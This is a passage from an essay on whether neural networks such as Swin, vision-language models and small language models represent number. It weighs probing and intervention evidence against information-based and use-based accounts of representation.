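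Sparse frames explain only part of the counting error. In exercise clips with twenty repetitions, increasing the frames per repetition from one to eight cut Cosmos-Reason2's error from 14.00 to 4.57. But even with eight frames per repetition, Qwen3-VL's error rose from 2.93 at five repetitions to 7.86 at twenty.

The parallel with Swin also has limits. Kajić and Nematzadeh had trained Swin's head for the task it failed, but using circles drawn differently. A language head chooses among a whole vocabulary, and nobody had trained it specifically to count push-ups. The probe learned from 1,000 labelled clips of the same kind as the test clips, so it corresponds to a new Swin head fitted only to Constant Size pictures, which would not test transfer.

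### A late layer that writes the wrong number

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) traces wrong counts in text-only language models to a single step. Venkatesh asked five small models how often a word appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and the two larger Qwen2.5 models answered correctly.

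Linear probes recovered the number of repetitions almost perfectly from every layer of Llama-3.2-1B after the first embedding step. Venkatesh applied the language head to the activations of intermediate layers to see what the model was about to answer. The leading number changed from 12 to 8 at the feed-forward network in layer 14 of 16. In the other two failing models, a feed-forward network at a similar relative depth produced the final wrong number.

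Venkatesh concludes that this step overwrites a correctly encoded count. If so, removing the step should restore the count. The table shows the results of removing it. In the smaller model, Venkatesh set the step's output to zero. The larger model's figures come from replacing that output with its average over lists of ten different words.

| Repetitions | Llama-3.2-1B, intact | Llama-3.2-1B, step removed | Llama-3.2-3B, step averaged |
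|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In the smaller model, the intervention corrected no wrong answers and made the one right answer wrong. The step had displaced the same number, 12, for every list of 8 to 15 words, so it was not blocking a correct count. In the larger model, the intervention brought every answer within one of the true number, whereas the intact model answers 14 for lists of ten, eleven and twelve words. Something close to the count was therefore available to the larger model's output, and a late step was blocking it.

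The probes are the weaker part of the study. Venkatesh fitted them to only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions. Each additional repetition also lengthens the prompt, so a probe that detected only prompt length would score just as well.

The wrong answers also depend on format, since Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B count ten words correctly when commas separate them. Like Swin, these language models failed on familiar numbers presented in a different way, whereas the Go model failed on new numbers of familiar stones.

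### How well current models count

Most of these failures come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and some of the models date from 2023. How well a model counts also depends heavily on the test. The table shows five results for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Study | Objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | 1 to 9 shapes of one colour, different forms | 67% |
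| Che and colleagues | 1 to 10 black dots | 73% |
| Fu and colleagues | 1 to 100 objects, choice of twelve answers | 84% |
| Che and colleagues | 1 to 10 realistic objects | 89% |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | 1 to 9 identical shapes | 91% |

The twelve options in the test by Fu and colleagues are far apart at the upper end (46, 74 and 100, for instance), so a rough estimate is often enough. Even so, the average accuracy of the four strongest models fell from 95% for 1 to 4 objects to 86% for 5 to 20 and 52% for 20 to 100. On 1 to 10 black dots, Qwen3-VL-8B was within one of the true number 95% of the time. Its errors with small sets are mostly near misses, whereas the Go model had zero accuracy.

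Newer models fail at a different point. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on grids of dots joined by lines. The questions were much harder than counting the dots. One was how many spanning trees a grid had, meaning the number of ways to keep just enough lines to connect all the dots without a loop. The model had to list every line it saw before answering.

When Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned in words, it made 144 errors. In 115 of them, its list of lines was exactly right. In the other 29, it also failed when Liu supplied the correct list as text. This gap can be detected without a probe, because the correct reading and the wrong answer both appear in the model's output. It is also a different kind of gap, because the model lacked a reliable way to carry out a long calculation in words. One 4 × 5 grid has 324,268 spanning trees, and the odds of an exact answer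 fell by a factor of 2.38 for every tenfold increase in the size of the answer.

Gemini 3.8 Flash overcame that obstacle by writing programs. When it was given an exact list of lines, its programs answered 57 of 60 questions correctly on grids from 7 × 7 to 10 × 10. Its accuracy was then limited by how well it read the picture. In a single reading of a large grid, it missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones. Liu had the model also read a rotated copy and settle disagreements between the two readings by looking at enlarged details. This way it listed every line correctly in 86 of 96 large grids, compared with 57 when it read the upright picture twice.

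A 10 × 10 grid of this kind has about 150 lines. None of these studies measures plain object counting in the strongest models available at the end of 2026, but Qwen3-VL-32B's collapse at fifteen stones is a poor guide to how well they count. A model that can list 150 items from a picture and count the list with a program can give the right number even if no layer encodes it.

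## Whether structure that a model does not use is a representation

Kajić and Nematzadeh use the word "representation" in two ways. When they introduce the transfer tests, they expect an abstract representation of number to be "agnostic to perceptual features of the stimulus", and they read the failures as a sign that the networks had not formed one. Despite these failures, they call the ordered clusters in the t-SNE plots "number representations". The Swin in the figure therefore represents number if the plot is the standard, but does not represent it abstractly if transfer is. The argument's fourth premise, that an order the network does not use still counts as a representation, relies on the plot as the standard.

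*Use and usability* (Baker et al., 2026) sorts the accounts of representation in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels: representations as information, as usable and as used. The premise needs the middle level, which one can call the information account. On this account, a state represents number if it carries information about number in a form orderly enough for something to use. On the use account, the rest of the system must also use the state as information about number.

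### The case for the information account

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation. In that thin sense, Swin's embeddings represent the pictures however the embeddings are ordered, so this usage does not support the premise.

Some neuroscientists use a stricter definition, on which a property is explicitly represented if a linear readout can recover it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reconstruct the reasoning for this definition in *Decoding the Brain* before rejecting it. On this reasoning, the cells of the retina already carry all the visual information that the brain can act on, so later processing can only put that information in a better format. Many models assume that a neuron takes a weighted sum of the signals it receives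 from other neurons, so information that a weighted sum can recover is available in a single step.

This reasoning applies better to Swin than to a brain, because we know that the component after the embedding is a weighted sum. Testolin and colleagues took a similar approach. They analysed their networks' activations without the layer that compares numbers, and concluded that the networks encoded number spontaneously.

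A second argument comes from learning. Teleosemantic theories tie a state's content to its function. *Representation and unexploited content* objects that these theories cannot account for content that a representation has before its owner can exploit it. Suppose a traveller owns a map but does not know what contour lines mean. After a minute's explanation, she can plan a flat route. The explanation changed her and not the map, so the map must have represented the heights all along. Refitting Swin's head would be similar. If a new head restored the skill, a strict use account would imply that the embeddings began to represent number only then, although no activation had changed.

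The comparison is imperfect because a surveyor drew the contour lines so that people could read heights from them, whereas training did not shape Swin's embeddings so that a new head could later extract number from them. A defender of the use account can also say that the embeddings only had the potential to represent number. That would explain why a new head could work without implying that the embeddings represented number when the model used the old one.

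The information account also has to say what "orderly" means. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, although the two systems write numbers differently. Binary code also shows that a linear readout does not require order. Suppose three activations hold the binary digits of the number of circles, so that

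n = 4a + 2b + c

This weighted sum always gives the exact number. But three is 011 and four is 100, so their embeddings differ in every digit and lie √3 apart, while three and seven (111) are only 1 apart. A plot of nearest neighbours would therefore look disordered. The philosopher Shea describes families of representations in which similar states stand for similar things, and argues that this organisation is an advantage because it supports useful computations. Swin's clusters appear to be organised this way, unlike the binary code. But the organisation is an advantage in Shea's sense only if later processing relies on it.

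### The case for the use account

Ritchie and colleagues reject the inference from decoding to representation because linear classifiers are "greedy", meaning they exploit any difference between conditions, including differences the brain does not use. For example, classifiers can tell which way a striped pattern is tilted from brain scans of the primary visual cortex, although one scanned volume is too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that code for tilt. Nobody is sure what the classifiers pick up. In another study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from V5, the area specialised for motion. Ranking areas by decoding accuracy would therefore wrongly place the primary visual cortex above V5 for motion. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* adds four conceptual challenges to the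 same inference.

Only part of this objection applies to Swin. A scanner blurs the signals of many thousands of cells, whereas researchers can record exactly the 768 activations that Swin's head receives. They still do not know which property a successful readout relies on, because white area and outline also rise with number in Constant Size pictures. They also have less excuse for using a classifier as a stand-in for the system's own decoder, because they can inspect that decoder.

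Another argument for requiring use is that a structure can't be mistaken unless something uses it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. On this view, the listeners' response determines what a call represents. A leopard alarm is true if running into a tree is the right thing to do, and otherwise false. A correlation between calls and leopards has no such standard, because a false alarm only weakens it. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post on interpretability, raises this objection to accounts that define representation by mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence. If the embedding of a six-circle picture landed among those for two circles, it could be called an outlier on the information account, but it could be called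 a mistake only if something read the embedding and treated it as "few".

Harding therefore proposes three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to perform a task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. The order of Swin's clusters is evidence only for the first.

Even a perfect head could not use the order of the clusters as such. Artiga (2026) roughly defines a structural representation as a mechanism that uses a correspondence between its own states and some domain to accomplish a task. The order is a relation between the embeddings of hundreds of pictures, but Swin processes one picture at a time and its head never compares two embeddings. At most, the head can use the position of a single embedding along one direction. Artiga doubts that the concept of structural representation is as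 useful to theory as recent authors expect, so it may matter little if Swin's clusters do not qualify.

### Pixels and untrained networks

The raw image is a problem for the information account. In Constant Size pictures, each circle covers about 1,257 white pixels, so summing the pixels recovers number almost perfectly. If linear decodability were enough for representation, the image itself would represent number, including in the pictures used for the published figure. A defender of the account can require a single readout to work for several stimulus types. The pixel sum would then fail, because it is the same for every number in Constant Area pictures. But a plot of one stimulus type would then no longer be evidence of a representation either.

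The use account has trouble with pixels too. If someone paints over four of six circles, a working network changes its answer from "many" to "few", so it uses something in the pixels that varies with number. Harding admits only probes that plausibly resemble the way the rest of the system decodes the information. At the input, though, the rest of the system is a network with 29 million parameters, so this restriction excludes very little. Without a condition on format, a use account would count almost everything that leads to a correct answer as a representation.

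The accounts conflict when applied to an untrained network. Linear readouts from networks with random weights can compare numbers well, and Cho and colleagues found a slightly larger share of number-selective units in an untrained AlexNet than in a trained one (7.7% against 5.7%), though the tuning was less sharp. An untrained network can represent number on the information account, but not on the use account, because it performs no task. Harding draws on Shea's theory, in which learning or selection must have stabilised the behaviour to be explained, and random weights produce no such behaviour.

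The information account's verdict is not absurd, since a newborn animal might also have a number sense before it has any use for one. But if random weights are enough to represent number, a representation of number in Swin's embeddings is no evidence that the network has "learned knowledge".

### One head and two types of picture

A head applies the same weights to every type of picture, so if its score depends on number in one type and not in another, the difference must come from the embedding. Number can move the embedding in different directions in different types of picture. In an invented example, a score above zero means "many", each added circle moves the embedding 2 units along a straight line, and the head's weights form a vector of length 1. Each circle then changes the score by 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the embedding's movement and the weight vector.

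| | Constant Area | Constant Size |
|---|---|---|
| Angle θ | 60° | 88° |
| Score for 1 circle | −3 | 1.50 |
| Score for 2 circles | −2 | 1.57 |
| Score for 6 circles | 2 | 1.85 |
| Score for 7 circles | 3 | 1.92 |
| Answers | few, few, many, many | many, many, many, many |

The embeddings are perfectly ordered by number in both columns, but in Constant Size the score rises only slightly with number. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically around 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 in size, which puts them within about two degrees of a right angle. A head with random weights would therefore respond to number about as strongly as this one. A model can use structure to different degrees, but a response no larger than chance should not count as use.

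Harding defines use relative to a task and its set of inputs, so the network in the example uses its information about number on Constant Area pictures but not on Constant Size pictures. The claim about Constant Area pictures is less certain than it seems, because radius falls as number rises in those pictures. An experimenter who removed the information about number from the embeddings would also remove the information about radius. Harding allows that when two properties cannot be separated in this way, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

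### An order that serves another output

A network can also use numerical order without ever outputting a number. *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain* (2020) describes a network that learned to identify which action, such as adding or removing an object, had changed one picture into the next. Its embeddings fell along a line, ordered almost perfectly by number of objects. Unsupervised clustering found separate groups for zero to eight objects and broader groups for larger numbers.

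This network and Swin are alike on the information account but may be very different on the use account. To tell adding from removing, the network only needs to determine which of the two embeddings lies further along the line, and it is trained on a task where this comparison helps. If it does make the comparison that way, it uses the order of the embeddings and so represents number, even though it would fail any test that required it to answer "few" or "many". Failing such a test therefore does not prove that a network makes no use of number.

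### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, which is how the speaker uses it on a given occasion and also depends on memory, attention and fatigue. Most people can't understand "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" when they first hear it. With pen and paper, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died. Nobody taught them any grammar in between, so they already had the competence when they first heard the sentence.

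Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of humans and machines. A machine, like a person, may fail a test because of a limit unrelated to the skill being tested, so Firestone argues for tests that place comparable constraints on both.

The circle experiment imposed few of the usual limits. It had no time pressure, required no memory, and used the same two answers as in training. But the training was ambiguous. Someone who learned the two answers from Constant Area cards, without hearing the words "few" and "many", could reasonably conclude that one answer meant large circles and the other small ones. They would then do badly on Constant Size cards because they had misunderstood the task, even if they could judge number.

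The excuse works for a person because there are other ways to reveal the competence. The experimenter can explain the task, or ask which of two cards has more circles. Swin has no other way to reveal it, because only the head comes after the final embedding. If the head's score does not depend on number, no part of the network uses the order. Someone could then build the competence from the encoder's output, but the network as a whole lacks it.

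A misplaced cut-off, by contrast, would only mask a competence, at least if the score followed number and not white area. If the score rose clearly with number on Constant Size pictures but always stayed above zero, changing one constant would restore the right answers, as pen and paper do for the sentence about the rat.

Kajić and Nematzadeh suggest that the classifier may not use the dimensions along which the embeddings differ. If they are right, the competence is missing rather than masked. Their explanation of the failure therefore counts against their stronger claim that the networks have knowledge they cannot apply in new situations.

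### Intact but less accessible: the case of dyslexia

A similar debate exists about people with dyslexia, many of whom have difficulty with tasks that involve manipulating speech sounds. Either their brains represent the sounds poorly, or the representations are intact but less accessible to other parts of the brain. Boets and colleagues (2013) scanned adults while they listened to speech. In adults with dyslexia, patterns of activity in the auditory cortex distinguished the sounds as well as they did in typical readers, but the connections from there to a frontal language area were weaker. The researchers concluded that the representations were intact but less accessible.

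Vandermosten and colleagues (2020) applied the same kind of analysis to children who were beginning to read. Patterns for two speech sounds were distinct in children without a family history of dyslexia but not in children with one, which suggests that the representations themselves can be impaired. But the distinctness of the patterns did not differ between children who later proved to have dyslexia and those who did not.

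Ritchie and colleagues' arguments apply to both studies. Equal decoding in two groups does not show that their brains use the same information, and information may be present even where decoding is poor. In macaques, for example, single-cell recordings show that certain areas strongly encode face identity, but classifiers could not recover it from scans of the same areas.

Comparing correct and incorrect answers can make such evidence more informative. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which people judged shapes in a scanner. In early visual areas, the shape's category was decodable whether or not the person answered correctly. In the lateral occipital complex, an area involved in recognising objects, it was decodable only when the answer was right, so the information there was the more likely basis for the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider even this insufficient,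 because an area can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. With Swin, the comparison could also fail if the network answers "many" to everything. Its correct answers would then all be for six and seven circles and its errors all for one and two, so the comparison would only contrast large numbers with small ones.

The parallel with Swin is also looser than the phrase "intact but less accessible" suggests. People with dyslexia successfully use their representations of speech sounds in everyday conversation, though they have difficulty using them for one kind of task. Nobody has shown that Swin uses the order in its figure.

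### Good number classification without number-selective units

Conversely, a model can perform well without the expected structure. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), Brandes, Groot and Alhama trained convolutional networks on computer-generated pictures of everyday objects such as bottles and doughnuts. Some networks learned to name the object, some to name the number (one of sixteen values from 1 to 30), and some to do both. The researchers then searched the 37,632 units of the last convolutional layer for number selectivity, using the same kind of test as Nasr and colleagues but with 16,000 pictures.

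The table shows the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, on new pictures of the training type. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.06.

| Trained to name | Number-selective units | Numbers they prefer | Score for naming the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 147 (0.39%) | Mostly 1 | Not trained for it; poor with fitted readouts |
| Number | 19 (0.05%) | 28 and 30 | 0.64 |
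| Both | 71 (0.19%) | Mostly 1 | 0.69 |

Number was hardest to read from the networks with the most number-selective units. Nineteen units that prefer 28 or 30 cannot explain how a network recognises three bottles. Both kinds of number-trained network scored about 0.54 on average on two harder sets, one with unfamiliar objects and one in which objects did not shrink as their number grew.

Brandes and colleagues infer that the networks encode number in patterns spread over many units. This is plausible because, with so many pictures, the selectivity test excludes a unit that responds even slightly to the type of picture. They did not remove units to see which ones the answers depend on, but they cite a 2024 study by Chapalain and colleagues in which leaving out the number-selective units improved the decoding of number.

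Their results for objects resemble the Swin case more closely. A readout fitted to the original pictures identified objects poorly in the harder sets, but readouts fitted to those sets did much better, so the information was present in a form that the original readout could not use.

The use account easily covers the number-trained networks, because their answers on unfamiliar objects are evidence that they use something closely related to number, wherever in the network it is. The information account can cover them too, as long as we look for order in the whole layer and not in single units.

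### Interventions that would satisfy each account

For the information account, the decisive change is a new linear head that also works on a type of stimulus it was not fitted to. If it worked, it would show that the model encodes number in an orderly form that doesn't depend on one way of drawing circles. A comparison with an untrained Swin would show how much of that order came from training.

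The use account requires the original head. Harding's test reduces the information about one property, leaves information about other properties as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For Swin, one can remove the number direction u from each embedding x while keeping the average embedding m:

x′ = x − u(u · (x − m))

If w is the head's weight vector, removing the direction u changes the score by exactly −(w · u)(u · (x − m)). In the invented example, all Constant Area scores become 0, so the head can no longer distinguish few from many. All Constant Size scores become 1.71, and every answer is still "many". Cho and colleagues removed directions in this way, with random directions as a control, but they measured the effect only on their own readouts. The use account requires the same measurement on the network's own answers.

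Harding recommends running this test on inputs that the system gets right, since a wrong answer can't get much worse. For wrong answers, a complementary test is to move the embedding until number probes give the true number, while keeping the results of probes for radius and white area unchanged. If the head's answer then becomes correct, the embedding had misrepresented the number. If the number probes already gave the true number before the change, the error comes from how the head uses the embedding.

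Both tests require pictures in which number varies separately from radius and area, and a network that gets many of them right. The Swin in the published figure meets neither requirement well. The Swins trained on five stimulus types are better candidates, because several gave sensible answers on a type they had not seen.
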